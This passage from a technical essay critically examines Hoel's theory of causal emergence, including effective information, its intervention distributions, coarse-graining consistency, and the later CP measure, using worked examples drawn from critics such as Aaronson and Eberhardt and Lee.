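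Equal proportions also make the result depend on where the finest description stops. Suppose the stable state turns out to consist of seven states, among which the system moves at random. The microscale now has 14 states in two groups of seven. Its EI rises from 0.54 bits to 1 bit, and the causal emergence disappears, although A and B behave exactly as before. Comolatti and Hoel accept that the theory is relative to a starting level, which need not be the most fundamental one. This is a problem for a criterion that should depend on the system and not on the analyst.

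Hoel argues that critics must either give up comparing scales or accept that causal emergence is possible. A third option is to let each description use the interventions that maximize its score. The capacity bound then applies, so the macro description's score can equal the microscale's but never exceed it. In the eight-state system both reach 1 bit, but the macro description does so with two states instead of eight, which is a good reason to prefer it.

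Aaronson and Hoel also disagree about whether one level must be the best. Aaronson says a rock falls both because someone let go of it and because spacetime is curved, and which answer is better depends on what the questioner wants to know. Hoel replied that most questions do not specify a scale, so we would still need some measure to choose one. That is fair, but it does not show that the measure should be EI. Hoel concedes in the primer that nobody has proved EI is the best measure of causal strength, and that a better one might show no emergence.

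### Other measures and other intervention distributions

Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, took up this possibility in the first version of the comparison described above. One of the measures, by the philosopher Ellery Eells, is the probability of the effect given the cause minus its probability without the cause:

P(e | c) − P(e | not c)

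David Lewis's measure divides this difference by P(e | c), and the psychologist Patricia Cheng's divides it by 1 − P(e | not c). Under certain assumptions, these three measures equal three quantities that Judea Pearl defined. The comparison also included the covariance of cause and effect, the average change from flipping one bit of the state, and EI.

Most of these measures need a distribution over possible causes, because "without the cause" has to mean that something else happened instead. Comolatti and Hoel tried three such distributions.

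The observational distribution weights each state by how often the system visits it when left alone. It can miss causes that never vary. For example, in a ring of gates that each copy the one before, all the gates may stay off forever. An observer would then find no information passing between them, even though each gate controls the next.

The maximum-entropy distribution, which EI normally uses, gives every state an equal chance of being set, so it can include absurd alternatives. For example, if a friend fails to water a plant and it dies, the Queen of England also failed to water it, and a measure that treats all alternatives alike counts both failures equally as causes. Comolatti and Hoel think the problem is manageable when the model includes only sensible alternatives, such as the states of a fixed set of logic gates.

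The local distribution, which they recommend, uses only states close to the actual one. For example, if the actual state is 001, it gives equal weight to 001 and the three states that differ from it in one digit. They acknowledge that the method doesn't settle how close a state must be to be included.

Comolatti and Hoel's 16-state model jumps back and forth between two groups of eight states, which serve as the macrostates. Emergence appeared under all three distributions, and also when they made the groups unequal, with 13 states and three. The 2025 version of the study also found emergence for most measures in small networks of noisy logic gates. The digit-flipping measure showed emergence in every condition tested, but Comolatti and Hoel count this against the measure, which they think tracks causation poorly.

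The one exception they report is overall EI under the observational distribution, which is the mutual information between successive states. It showed no emergence, as follows from the data-processing inequality. When a system runs by itself, the frequency of a macrostate is automatically the sum of the frequencies of its microstates, which is the condition Aaronson demanded.

By the same reasoning, overall EI cannot show emergence in the equal-sized version of the model under uniform interventions either. Setting all 16 states equally often already puts the system in each group half the time, so the microscale's EI is at least 1 bit, however noisy or degenerate the microscale is. The macro description's EI is exactly 1 bit. With groups of 13 and three, setting the two groups equally often does change how often the system is put in each. If every state moves at random to any state in the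 other group, the microscale's EI is about 0.70 bits and the macro description's is still 1 bit.

Comolatti and Hoel reply to the exception that some individual transitions still have higher effect information at the macro level, even under the observational distribution. But the micro-level average can easily include weak transitions that fall below the macro score, even when the average itself is at least as high as that score. They also argue that mutual information computed from observations is not a causal measure, as the copying gates show. This is a good argument against the observational distribution, but it does not answer Aaronson. He could set every microstate equally often, which would reveal what the copying gates do, and then add up the probabilities for the macrostates.

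The other measures are not forms of mutual information, so the inequality does not explain their results. In the equal-sized model, every state again moves at random to one of the eight states in the other group, so a particular state leads to a particular state in that group with probability 1/8. The other 15 states, set equally often, lead there with an average probability of about 0.06. Eells's measure is the difference, about 0.07. If the cause is still one exact state but the effect is "any state in the other group", the effect is certain given the cause and has a probability of 7/15 without it, so the measure rises to 0.53. If the cause also becomes a whole group, the measure reaches 1.

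The weights do not change here, so Aaronson's criticism does not explain the increase. Much of the increase comes from making the effect less specific, since a vaguer outcome is easier to bring about reliably. EI penalizes this because a description with fewer states has a lower maximum score, which helps explain why EI was the most conservative measure in the study. Eells's measure has no such penalty. The comparison is good evidence that coarse causal relationships are often more reliable than fine ones, but it does not show that the microscale contains less causal information.

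### What a system could transmit and what it does

In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee (2022) raise a separate problem with Hoel's analogy to communication. Channel capacity is a normative concept because it describes how a sender ought to use a channel. A sender who uses the wrong mix of signals transmits less than the channel allows. Similarly, a high score for a macro description shows what a system could transmit if something set its macrostates in the right proportions. Eberhardt and Lee conclude that Hoel's theory identifies potential causal emergence, and that actual emergence would need separate evidence that something does set the macrostates this way.

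The eight-state system shows how much the two can differ. If it starts in one of its noisy states and is left alone, it stays among them forever, so its macrostate never changes. Knowing its exact state also doesn't help predict the next one. It therefore transmits no information from one moment to the next at either level. It would transmit the full bit only if something outside the system put it in the stable state half the time.

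Hoel (2017) partly anticipates this by suggesting that natural processes may intervene on a system with regular frequencies, which for some systems may match those of the macro experiment. Defenders could measure what actually drives a system and show that its macrostates occur about equally often. The macro score would then describe the system's ordinary behaviour. However, the microscale would also lose its disadvantage, because the micro description scores at least as high under those same frequencies. In the eight-state system, both would score 1 bit, so the emergence would disappear.

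A defender can reply that causal claims are supposed to cover what could happen. A fire alarm that has never gone off still has the power to wake people, and an observational measure would not capture that power. This is a fair defence of using interventions that the system seldom receives, but it supports many different intervention distributions and doesn't favour equal weights on the macrostates. Jacques Distler argues in the comments under Aaronson's post that choosing one distribution from all the possible ones adds information that the microscale does not supply. He also notes that the uniform distribution loses its special status when the set of states is infinite. This is a problem for neural networks too, because their activations are continuous.

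### Better explanations or stronger causes

In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, Dewhurst (2020) accepts that EI measures something useful but denies that it measures extra causation. EI belongs to the interventionist tradition, in which X causes Y if changing X would change Y. This tradition was developed mainly to clarify causal explanation in science, and Dewhurst doubts that it can establish new causal powers at a higher level.

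A more direct argument is that every intervention on a macrostate is also an intervention on some microstate, since nobody can flip a switch without moving its atoms. If the macro intervention had more causal power, there would have to be a matching increase at the microscale, which has undergone the same intervention. Dewhurst finds no such increase and concludes that the emergence is epistemic, meaning that the higher-level description helps people understand the system better without adding to what the system does.

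Defenders can accept much of this, since their theory was never that macrostates add new forces. They can also ask what a causal power would be beyond a reliable response to intervention. Dewhurst allows that if causation is nothing more than this, the weaker kind of emergence may be all anyone needs. It would also be enough for choosing how to describe a neural network, since the researcher only wants a description that makes the network understandable.

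Dewhurst suggests using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of real patterns to make such a gain objective. In James Ladyman and Don Ross's version, a pattern is real if it supports predictions and encodes something about the system more efficiently than a state-by-state listing would. An encoding's efficiency does not depend on anyone's opinion. But efficient encoding is a form of compression, and Hoel (2017) distinguishes causal emergence from theories based on compression, arguing that a compressed description can at best match the original. Defending the macro description as a real pattern therefore relies on a different criterion from EI, and the two criteria could favour different levels.

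The epistemic reading also makes it harder to justify a uniform distribution over interventions. Eberhardt and Lee argue that if the score reflects what an investigator knows, someone who knows the field may have good reasons to prefer another distribution and to revise it as evidence comes in. There would then be a set of acceptable macro descriptions, and two researchers with different background knowledge could calculate different best levels for the same system.

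## How the score depends on the choice of coarse-graining

EI depends on how the microstates inside each macrostate are weighted, as well as on the weights of the macrostates themselves. Hoel's rule for setting a macrostate weights its microstates equally and averages their effects. This is harmless if the microstates all have the same effects, but EI is sometimes higher for groupings whose members behave differently.

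### Ambiguous interventions

An intervention on a macrostate is ambiguous if its effect depends on which microstate realizes the macrostate. Eberhardt and Lee's *Causal Emergence* uses an example from Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines. Total cholesterol is made up of HDL and LDL, which have different effects on heart disease. Suppose each unit of LDL adds 2 points to a person's risk and each unit of HDL removes 1. Raising total cholesterol by 10 units then adds 20 points if the increase is all LDL, removes 10 if it is all HDL, and adds 5 if it is half of each. Eberhardt and Lee suspect that this ambiguity is why medicine came to treat HDL and LDL separately.

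Hoel's averaging rule amounts to assuming that the increase is always half HDL and half LDL. This gives a definite answer, 5 points, but real diets and drugs need not produce that mixture. Eberhardt and Lee raise the same objection with the example of setting a thermostat to 80°F. The rule averages over every arrangement of air molecules with that temperature, including very uneven ones that would have unusual effects. They think it would be more realistic to use a single arrangement, such as the one closest to the room's actual state.

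Hoel's use of an average is defensible because someone who controls only the macrostate will get some mixture of microstates, and an average describes what to expect. But EI assumes a mixture in advance, whereas a clinical trial measures the one a treatment actually produces. The assumption matters less when the microstates have similar effects, so a good criterion should avoid merging states with very different effects.

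### Merging states with different effects

Eberhardt and Lee searched three-state systems for cases where EI fails to do this. One of the systems they found has these transition probabilities:

| Present state | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

States 1 and 2 behave differently. From state 1 the system usually stays, while from state 2 it is almost as likely to move to state 1 as to stay. The microscale's EI is 0.6787 bits. Merging states 1 and 2 gives a macrostate that persists with probability 0.85, the average of 0.8 and 0.9, and raises EI to 0.6788 bits. No other grouping has a higher EI, so the merged description is the best one by the theory's criterion, though it beats the microscale by only 0.0001 bits. In the terms of the previous section, merging loses 0.0981 bits and reweighting gains 0.0982.

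If 0.1 of probability moves within the first row, so that it reads (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), states 1 and 2 have exactly the same chance of leaving the pair, 0.1. The merged state's effect on the next macrostate is then unambiguous. Yet the microscale now has the higher EI, at 0.7610 bits against 0.7583 for the macro description. Merging loses only information about which member of the pair comes next, and that information still raises the microscale's EI even though the macro description leaves it out by design.

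The original example is less damaging than it looks, because most of the difference between the two states is also in movement within the pair. An intervention on the merged state leads out of the pair with probability 0.2 or 0.1, depending on the microstate. A system in Eberhardt and Lee's appendix is a stronger example. Its rows are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0, 1), and EI is again higher when the first two states are merged, at 0.61 bits against 0.60. Here the same macro intervention leads out of the pair with probability 0.3 or 0.1, and a researcher who used only the merged description could not explain the difference.

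### Dynamical consistency

A coarse-graining is dynamically consistent if coarse-graining a state and then evolving it gives the same result as evolving it first and coarse-graining afterwards. For a transition matrix T, this means that any two microstates i and k in the same macrostate A have the same total probability of moving to each macrostate B:

Σ T(i, j) = Σ T(k, j), summing over every j in B

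Probability theorists call this property strong lumpability. When it holds, every mixture inside a macrostate gives the same macro transition probabilities.

A description can be consistent even if it discards almost all the detail of a system. Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, discusses the Ehrenfest urn model, in which labelled balls lie in two urns and at each step one ball, picked at random, moves to the other urn. If the first urn holds 30 of 100 balls, its count falls with probability 0.3, whichever 30 balls they are. Counting the balls in the first urn therefore reduces about 10³⁰ microstates to 101 macrostates, and the current count is enough to determine the probabilities for the next one.

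The first three-state merger fails the test. If the system starts in the merged state, the macro matrix gives a probability of 0.2775 that it has left the pair after two steps. The true probability is 0.35 from state 1 and 0.23 from state 2, and their average, 0.29, doesn't match either. The altered version, with 0.8 in the first row, passes exactly. Choosing by EI therefore means accepting the inconsistent merger and rejecting the consistent one.

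Eberhardt and Lee also show that the description with the highest EI can depend on the length of a time step. Their example system has a transition matrix with rows (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). The highest-scoring description merges states 1 and 2 over one step but keeps all three states separate over two steps.

| Time span | Micro EI (bits) | Lost by merging | Gained by reweighting | Macro EI (bits) |
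|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.283 | 0.032 | 0.060 | 0.311 |
| Two steps | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.049 |

They conclude that abstraction (moving to a coarser description) and marginalization (skipping the intermediate time) do not commute in Hoel's theory. In their example, finding the best one-step description and then running it for two steps gives two states, while working out the two-step transitions first and then finding the best description gives three.

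But the merger is dynamically consistent. States 1 and 2 each move to state 3 with probability 0.5 and stay within the pair with probability 0.5. The macro matrix has rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), and its two-step matrix has rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5). Computing the two-step micro matrix first and then merging states 1 and 2 gives the same result, and the two methods agree for any number of steps. Selection by EI fails here even though the macro dynamics are correct.

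This narrows Eberhardt and Lee's objection but doesn't remove it, since EI is supposed to make the selection. The objection also matters for neural networks, where layers take the place of time steps. The grouping of one layer's states that scores highest for effects on the next layer may not score highest for effects two layers on, so a researcher would have to choose how many layers to span as well as the level of abstraction.

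### Ties between unrelated descriptions

A system has only one maximum EI, but several coarse-grainings may reach it. Some ties are unavoidable, because as two states become more alike, merging them and keeping them apart must at some point score equally. These ties are fairly harmless, since one description is a coarser version of the other.

Eberhardt and Lee conjecture that a worse kind of tie exists, in which a five-state system has a three-state and a two-state description that both reach the maximum EI, but the two-state description is not a coarsening of the three-state one. They could not find an example, even numerically.

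A tie is easy to construct if the two descriptions may have the same number of states. Take four states, where state 3 leads to state 2 and the other three all lead to state 1. The microscale scores 0.81 bits. Of the 15 possible groupings, two share the top score of 0.92 bits. One merges state 4 with state 1, and the other merges it with state 2. Both are dynamically consistent, so the consistency test cannot break the tie. Merging states 1, 2 and 4, which all lead to state 1, would give a score of zero because every state would then lead to the merged one.

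Exact ties may be rare in practice. Near-ties are a bigger concern, because researchers usually have to estimate transition probabilities from data. When the scores of two coarse-grainings differ by only 0.0001 bits, as in the first example, a new sample could easily reverse their ranking.

Systems with continuous variables can have infinitely many best coarse-grainings. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* (Liu, Yuan and Zhang, 2024) studies systems in which the next state is a fixed matrix A times the current state, plus Gaussian noise. A coarse-graining here replaces the original variables with a few weighted combinations of them. In three dimensions, the weights of each combination can lie anywhere on an ellipse and still give the maximum score.

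In their solution, all of these optimal maps keep the same subspace and discard the same information. They differ only in the coordinates they use for what they keep. This difference matters here because the choice between neurons and features is largely a choice of coordinates, though it would be trivial for many other purposes. Two sets of directions that span the same space of activations can look very different to a researcher, but in these linear systems they have the same EI.

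### Trivial solutions in learned coarse-grainings

Nobody can check every possible grouping of a large system, so some researchers train neural networks to find good ones. *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (Zhang and Liu, 2022) points out a danger in maximizing EI alone. If a map sends every microstate to the number 1, the macro variable never changes, so the macro dynamics are perfectly simple. They can have a high EI even though the map has discarded all information about the system.

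A continuous macro variable that only ever takes one value can still have a high EI. The calculation sets the variable to every value in some wide interval, whether or not the real system ever produces those values, so the rule "stay where you are" looks highly informative. This cannot happen with a finite list of states, because a description with only one macrostate has an EI of log₂ 1, or zero.

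A change of units is enough to cause a milder version of the problem. For a single variable that follows x′ = ax + noise, where the noise has standard deviation σ and the experimenter sets x uniformly over an interval of length L, Liu and colleagues calculate

EI = ln(|a|L / (σ√(2πe)))

This is in nats, units of about 1.44 bits. If we record x in units 100 times as large, a stays the same and σ becomes 100 times smaller. If L also stays the same, EI rises by ln 100, or 4.6 nats, though nothing about the system has changed. Liu and colleagues prevent unlimited gains of this kind by capping how much uncertainty per dimension the coarse-graining may remove. They call the cap η, and it reappears in their formula for the largest possible causal emergence:

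largest gain = (average of ln|λ| over the k kept directions) − (average of ln|λ| over all n directions) + η

The λs are the eigenvalues of A, which measure how much the system stretches or shrinks along each eigenvector. The best coarse-graining keeps the k directions with the largest eigenvalues. Liu and colleagues set η to 0.35 in one example and 0 in another, so the amount of emergence depends partly on the researcher's choice of η.

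The formula divides EI by the number of dimensions to make descriptions of different sizes comparable. The score is then an average of the k largest values, which cannot rise as k grows, so a description with one variable scores at least as well as a description with several. The only exception is for directions that rotate into each other, which have to stay together in pairs. Without other constraints, the measure favours the smallest description almost regardless of how the system works.

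The Neural Information Squeezer guards against trivial solutions by requiring that the macro variables also predict the microstate. It works in several steps:

1. An invertible neural network, whose calculation can run backwards exactly, turns the p numbers of the microstate into p new numbers without losing anything.
2. The method keeps q of these as the macrostate and discards the rest.
3. A second network predicts the macrostate at the next time step.
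4. The method fills in the discarded numbers with random ones and runs the invertible network backwards, which gives a prediction of the next microstate.

Formally, the distance between this prediction and the actual microstate must be less than a small number ε. The map that sends everything to 1 fails this test because its macrostate contains no information the decoder could use to predict the microstate. In practice, Zhang and Liu train the networks to minimize the prediction error for each value of q, then choose the q with the highest EI per dimension. Given samples from Hoel's system, which has seven noisy states and one stable state, the method selected a single macro variable that separated the stable state from the other seven, just as Hoel's own coarse-graining does.

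This result is encouraging, but prediction error shaped the grouping, and EI only chose how many dimensions to keep. A later version by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, maximizes EI directly while keeping the prediction error under a threshold. They tested it on a simulated epidemic, giving it two noisy copies each of the healthy and infected shares of the population. It recovered the underlying two-variable dynamics and predicted ten steps ahead better than the networks they compared it with. They set the threshold at 0.3 standard deviations after seeing that the relation between error and noise changed beyond that point. This is sensible, but another researcher could reasonably choose a different value.

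Requiring a macrostate to predict the microstate can also be too strict. In the urn model, knowing that each urn holds 50 balls doesn't help predict which urn a particular ball is in. A tight limit on prediction error would therefore rule out the count as a macrostate, even though it is perfectly consistent and follows a simple law. Temperature would fail for the same reason. The requirement suits systems whose microstates are noisy copies of a few hidden variables, as in the epidemic test. It is less suitable when the higher level is useful because it ignores real detail.

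### Merging only states with the same effects

Eberhardt and Lee prefer to drop EI and merge states only when they have the same effects. Eberhardt had earlier developed this approach, causal feature learning, with Krzysztof Chalupka and Pietro Perona. Their *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) applies it to images that influence some target behaviour. Two images belong to the same macrostate if intervening to show either one gives the same probability of the behaviour. This criterion needs no assumption about how often anyone performs each intervention, so it avoids the disputes over uniform weights.

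The philosopher Stephen Yablo's idea of proportionality also implies that the right level of description for a cause depends on how finely we describe its effect. A cause is proportional to its effect if it is described as coarsely as possible without leaving out anything that makes a difference to the effect. Eberhardt and Lee illustrate this with a penalty kick. Predicting exactly where the ball will cross the goal line takes a very precise description of the kick, but a much coarser one is enough for a goalkeeper who only wants to know whether to dive left or right.

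The rule can be useful despite being strict, because which states it merges depends on how the effect is defined. Hoel's example system has seven noisy states and one stable state. If the effect is the exact next state, the rule merges nothing, because no two states have the same probabilities for it. If the effect is only whether the system ends up in the noisy group or the stable state, the rule merges all seven noisy states, because they have the same effect.

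Real systems seldom contain states with exactly the same effects. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), which extends the method, notes that the resulting macro variables may be little or no coarser than the micro ones. In practice, researchers merge states with similar effects, so they have to choose a measure of similarity and a tolerance. The choice of measure matters in the three-state systems. The absolute differences between the first two rows add up to 0.8 both before and after the change of 0.1, but the difference between the two states' chances of leaving the pair falls from 0.1 to zero.

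How the rule groups a trained network's activations depends heavily on the chosen effect. If the effect is the label an image classifier outputs, the rule groups a layer's activation vectors by the label they lead to. That description is perfectly unambiguous, but it doesn't explain how the network reaches the label. If the effect is the exact list of output probabilities, almost no two activation vectors will count as the same. Useful descriptions probably lie between these extremes, and to find them someone has to specify an intermediate effect. In InceptionV1, for example, the pathways for left-facing and right-facing dogs' heads have the same effect on a neuron that responds to either, but different effects on the neurons that distinguish the two directions.

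### Coarsening causes and effects separately

The four-state tie arose because EI uses the same grouping for the present state and the next one. If we group them differently, we can merge states 1, 2 and 4 as causes, since they all do the same thing, while keeping states 1 and 2 apart as effects. The score rises to 1 bit, and we no longer have to decide whether state 4 belongs with state 1 or state 2.

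Eberhardt and Lee recommend this change and suggest that it would also fix another fault, which they attribute to using the same grouping for causes and effects. In a system with rows (0, 0.2, 0.8), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1), states 2 and 3 have identical effects, but maximizing EI leaves them separate. Separate groupings do not solve this. Merging states 2 and 3 only as causes gives 0.108 bits, compared with 0.113 for leaving them separate. The merger loses no information, but it raises the weight on state 1 from one third to one half, which happens to lower EI in this system. Separate groupings therefore help only if such changes in the weights no longer raise or lower the score.

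Coarsening only the cause doesn't remove ambiguity either. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) includes a version of EI that groups present states but leaves the next state in full detail. This version sets each macrostate by choosing uniformly among its microstates, so the result still averages over their different effects.

With separate groupings, the description of one step may not connect to the description of the next. A middle layer is an effect of the layer before it and a cause of the layer after it. A circuit that spans several layers needs one set of variables for the middle layer that works in both roles, and that set may have to be finer than either role requires alone.

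### Requiring dynamical consistency

Another remedy is to apply a score such as EI only to coarse-grainings that are consistent with the microscale. Hoel (2025) now does this in *Causal Emergence 2.0* by starting the system in every possible state, following it for five steps at both levels, and discarding any coarse-graining whose predictions differ at all from the microscale's. This removes ambiguity about the next macrostate and would exclude the first three-state merger.

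Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, build the same idea into a general framework based on category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures and the maps between them. They treat the map from microstates to macrostates and the map from micro dynamics to macro dynamics as separate choices, which a closure condition then links:

coarse-grain(evolve(x)) = macro-evolve(coarse-grain(x))

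For a transition matrix, this is the lumpability condition given above. They note that the original theory maximized a quantity that did not account for violations of this condition. Since few real systems satisfy it exactly, they define a closure defect, the largest gap between the two sides over the states of interest, and allow descriptions whose defect is below a set tolerance. If we measure the gap as the error in the probability of leaving the pair, the first three-state merger has a defect of 0.05, so a tolerance of 0.1 would allow it but 0.01 would not.

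Consistency alone is not enough to choose a level. Merging every state into one is always consistent, as Liu and Zhang point out, and so is merging nothing. They therefore also require a coarse-graining to improve some chosen property of the description, and accept that the best coarse-graining depends on the property and may not be unique. Hoel agrees that a consistent description may contribute nothing causally.

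Adding EI as the chosen property brings back most of the earlier difficulties. The merger that EI selects over one step but rejects over two is consistent. So are both of the tied four-state descriptions and the merger that EI rejects after the change of 0.1. A consistency test can identify which descriptions are safe to use, but several usually pass, and EI's ranking of them still depends on the time span and the weight given to each macrostate.

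## Causal emergence across many scales at once

The original theory selects only the coarse-graining with the highest EI. That is awkward for a system like a computer, which engineers can usefully describe by its circuits, its machine code or its operating system. Hoel therefore revised the theory in 2025. Causal Emergence 2.0 treats every coarse-graining as a scale of the system, scores each scale, and keeps those that improve on the finer scales beneath them. Hoel also changed the score and holds that emergence no longer depends on the choice of intervention distribution, which would answer Aaronson's objection.

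### Sufficiency, necessity and CP

The new score starts from two properties of a cause c and an effect e:

sufficiency = P(e | c)

necessity = 1 − P(e | not c)

Here "not c" means that the experimenter sets some other state. With the faulty bulb, turning the switch up lights the bulb 80% of the time, and the bulb never lights when the switch is down. "Up" therefore has a sufficiency of 0.8 for "on" and a necessity of 1. Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives 0.8. This calculation is the same as Eells's measure. To score a whole scale, Hoel averages the result over all transitions, weighted by how often each occurs under the chosen interventions.

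Determinism extends sufficiency from a single effect to everything a cause might lead to. Specificity, which is 1 minus degeneracy, plays the same role for necessity. Hoel combines them in the same way and calls the result CP, for "causal primitives":

CP = determinism + specificity − 1

This is the effectiveness of the original theory under a new name. The change is that Hoel no longer multiplies it by log₂ n.

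This fixes one failure of the original theory. EI shows no emergence in the system with two sets of four noisy states, but merging each set into one state raises CP from 0.33 to 1.

### Crediting each scale with its own gain

Hoel follows a single path up from the microscale, merging more states at each step and measuring the resulting change in CP (ΔCP). In one eight-state system, four states have identical transition probabilities. Merging those four raises CP from 0.66 to 1, and further merging does not increase it. Hoel lists as a limitation that another path could divide the increase in CP differently among its steps.

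Abel Jansma and Hoel removed this limitation in *Engineering Emergence* by considering all paths together. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. List every partition of the states (4,140 partitions for eight states).
2. Build the transition matrix for each partition and calculate its CP, setting that partition's states equally often.
3. Work out which partitions are finer versions of which others.
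4. From each partition's CP, subtract the highest CP of any finer version of it.
5. Keep the partitions whose remainder exceeds a small threshold.

In symbols, for a partition P,

ΔCP(P) = CP(P) − max CP(Q), over all Q finer than P

The microscale has no finer scale beneath it, so its ΔCP equals its CP. ΔCP is negative for any partition that has a lower CP than one of its finer versions.

In the paper's six-state example, the microscale has a CP of 0.63. One grouping into three macrostates lowers CP to 0.13 because it makes the transitions much noisier. Grouping the states into well-chosen pairs raises CP to 0.84. In a five-state example with one source, a two-state cycle and two sinks, only five of the 52 partitions contribute. The largest contribution comes from the partition into source, cycle and sinks, which is the one a person would pick.

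Jansma and Hoel classify systems by where the gains fall. A top-heavy system has its largest gains at the coarsest scales, a bottom-heavy one has them near the microscale, and other systems peak in between. They grew networks of 40 nodes in which new nodes were more likely to attach to well-connected ones, and treated each node as a state and each link as a possible transition. The systems were bottom-heavy when this tendency was weak and top-heavy when it was strong. They also built systems with only one contributing macroscale, using cycles of states in which the system stays in its current state with probability 0.2 and otherwise moves to the next. Merging states in a cycle produces a gain only if the whole cycle is merged.

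The method is less selective on Hoel's original system of seven noisy states and one stable state. Every partition that keeps the stable state separate improves on all its finer versions:

| Number of states | CP | ΔCP | Partitions with this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 21 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 140 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 350 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 301 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 63 |
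| 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 1 |

The profile is top-heavy, as it should be, but 877 scales contribute in a system whose only structure is the difference between the noisy states and the stable one. Their contributions add up to about 67, although CP cannot exceed 1, because the method counts the same improvement separately for hundreds of equivalent groupings. Such contributions are hard to call unique or non-redundant, as the paper does. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that the contributions don't generally add up to the maximum CP, and they suggest using Shapley values, a method from game theory that would preserve the total. Raising the threshold also shortens the list, to 65 scales at 0.1 and one at 0.2, but then the researcher decides its length.

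### Whether emergence still depends on the interventions

Jansma and Hoel set the states of each scale equally often, as the original theory does, but say that the existence of emergence no longer depends on this. Writing CP out shows why emergence can survive without that assumption. The 1s cancel, leaving

CP = (H(mean row) − average of H(row)) / log₂ n = I / log₂ n

where both averages use the chosen intervention weights and I is the mutual information between the present state and the next one. If the experimenter performs the same interventions at both levels, the data-processing inequality still applies and merging states cannot raise I. Any rise in CP must then come from the divisor.

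In the eight-state system, setting every microstate equally often gives 0.54 bits at both levels. CP nevertheless rises:

micro CP = 0.54 / log₂ 8 = 0.54 / 3 = 0.18

macro CP = 0.54 / log₂ 2 = 0.54 / 1 = 0.54

CP triples only because the divisor falls from 3 to 1, which supports Aaronson's objection.

Hoel tested the claim on the system with two sets of four states, using the distribution the system settles into at each level. If the system is equally likely to start in either set, I is 1 bit at both levels, and CP again rises from 0.33 to 1 only because the divisor is smaller. Hoel then made the system gradually more likely to stay in its current state. Halfway through, it stays with probability 0.625, and I is 1.45 bits at the microscale and 1 bit at the macroscale. CP still rises from 0.48 to 1, so by the theory's measure there is substantial emergence even though the macro description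 has lost almost a third of the information.

Some distributions remove the emergence. If this system always starts in the same set, it stays there, so the observed macrostate never varies and macro CP is zero. The claim is therefore correct only in the sense that emergence can occur without equal weights. The weights also affect the amount of emergence. In the eight-state system, the gain is 0.82 with equal weights at each level and 0.36 with the micro weights carried up to the macro level.

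The version of CP based on sufficiency and necessity has no divisor, so it needs a separate check. When every microstate in the eight-state system is set equally often, its average is 0.14. Describing only the effect as "noisy" or "stable" raises it to 0.25, and describing the cause that way too raises it to 1. The score of 1 doesn't depend on how often each microstate is set, provided both macrostates sometimes occur. No single noisy state is necessary for anything at the microscale, because the alternative to it is usually another noisy state with the same effects, whereas at the macroscale the alternative to "noisy" is the stable state. Hoel can fairly call this an example of multiple realizability. However, the microscale score measures the effect of replacing a particular noisy state, while the macroscale score measures the effect of leaving the noisy group altogether, so the rise doesn't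 show that the microscale is missing any information.

### Dividing by the number of states

Hoel justifies the division by arguing that EI puts coarse descriptions at a disadvantage because they have fewer states, which makes it unsuitable for tracking how causation changes across scales. CP measures how close a scale comes to perfectly reliable and distinct causal relationships, given its size. Similarly, a network engineer might want to know what fraction of a cable's capacity is in use as well as how much data it carries.

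CP is also less sensitive to how finely the microscale is divided. Splitting the stable state into seven removed the emergence under EI, but it remains under CP, where the 14-state microscale scores 1/log₂ 14, or about 0.26, and the two-state description still scores 1.

But dividing by log₂ n also sets an exchange rate between information and simplicity. Under the same interventions, a coarse description with m states beats a fine one with n states whenever

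macro I / micro I > log₂ m / log₂ n

A description that reduces eight states to two can raise CP by keeping only a little over a third of the information. This is a reasonable way to reward compact descriptions, but it makes CP resemble a measure of compression, and Hoel wants to distinguish causal emergence from merely convenient compression. The information is causal because it comes from interventions, but CP rises because there is more of it per bit of description.

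Choosing descriptions by CP favours very small ones. For two separate cycles of four states, with the probabilities Jansma and Hoel use, the microscale carries 2.28 bits and has a CP of 0.76. Merging each cycle into one state raises CP to 1 but leaves only 1 bit, which identifies the cycle the system is in. The description with the higher CP therefore omits how the cycles work. In the six-state example too, the well-chosen pairs raise CP from 0.63 to 0.84 but reduce the information from about 1.63 bits to 1.33, so the original theory would have kept the microscale.

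Hoel suggests that large, structured systems may always have some macroscale with a CP close to 1. This is plausible, since a two-state description needs only one reliable distinction to score that high. If Hoel is right, a high CP would be weak evidence that a description captures most of how a system works.

Hoel offers two ways to choose a single level when a researcher needs one. The first is to take the scale with the highest CP, breaking ties in favour of more states. The second is to restore the size term, which brings back EI. For the two cycles, the first method gives the two-state description and the second gives the microscale.

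### Inconsistent scales and earlier objections

Hoel's paper discards every scale that is not dynamically consistent with the microscale, while Jansma and Hoel keep them. They say that checking for consistency did not change their results significantly, but they don't show the data.

It can make a large difference in other systems. In the first three-state example from Eberhardt and Lee's *Causal Emergence*, the inconsistent merger raises EI by only 0.0001 bits but raises CP from 0.43 to 0.68. Interventions on the merged state are ambiguous, so Hoel's filter would exclude this scale, but the later method would list it as a substantial contributor.

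Jansma and Hoel say that the revision negates earlier mathematical criticisms, and cite Eberhardt and Lee. This is partly right for the criticism that abstraction and marginalization don't always commute. In the system where EI favours a merger over one time step but rejects it over two, CP favours the merger both times, with gains of 0.13 and 0.02. CP also favours the consistent merger that EI narrowly rejected. These are improvements, but CP favours mergers in general, and two examples don't establish that the operations always commute. The revision answers the criticism about ambiguous interventions only if the consistency filter stays in place.

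### Practical limits

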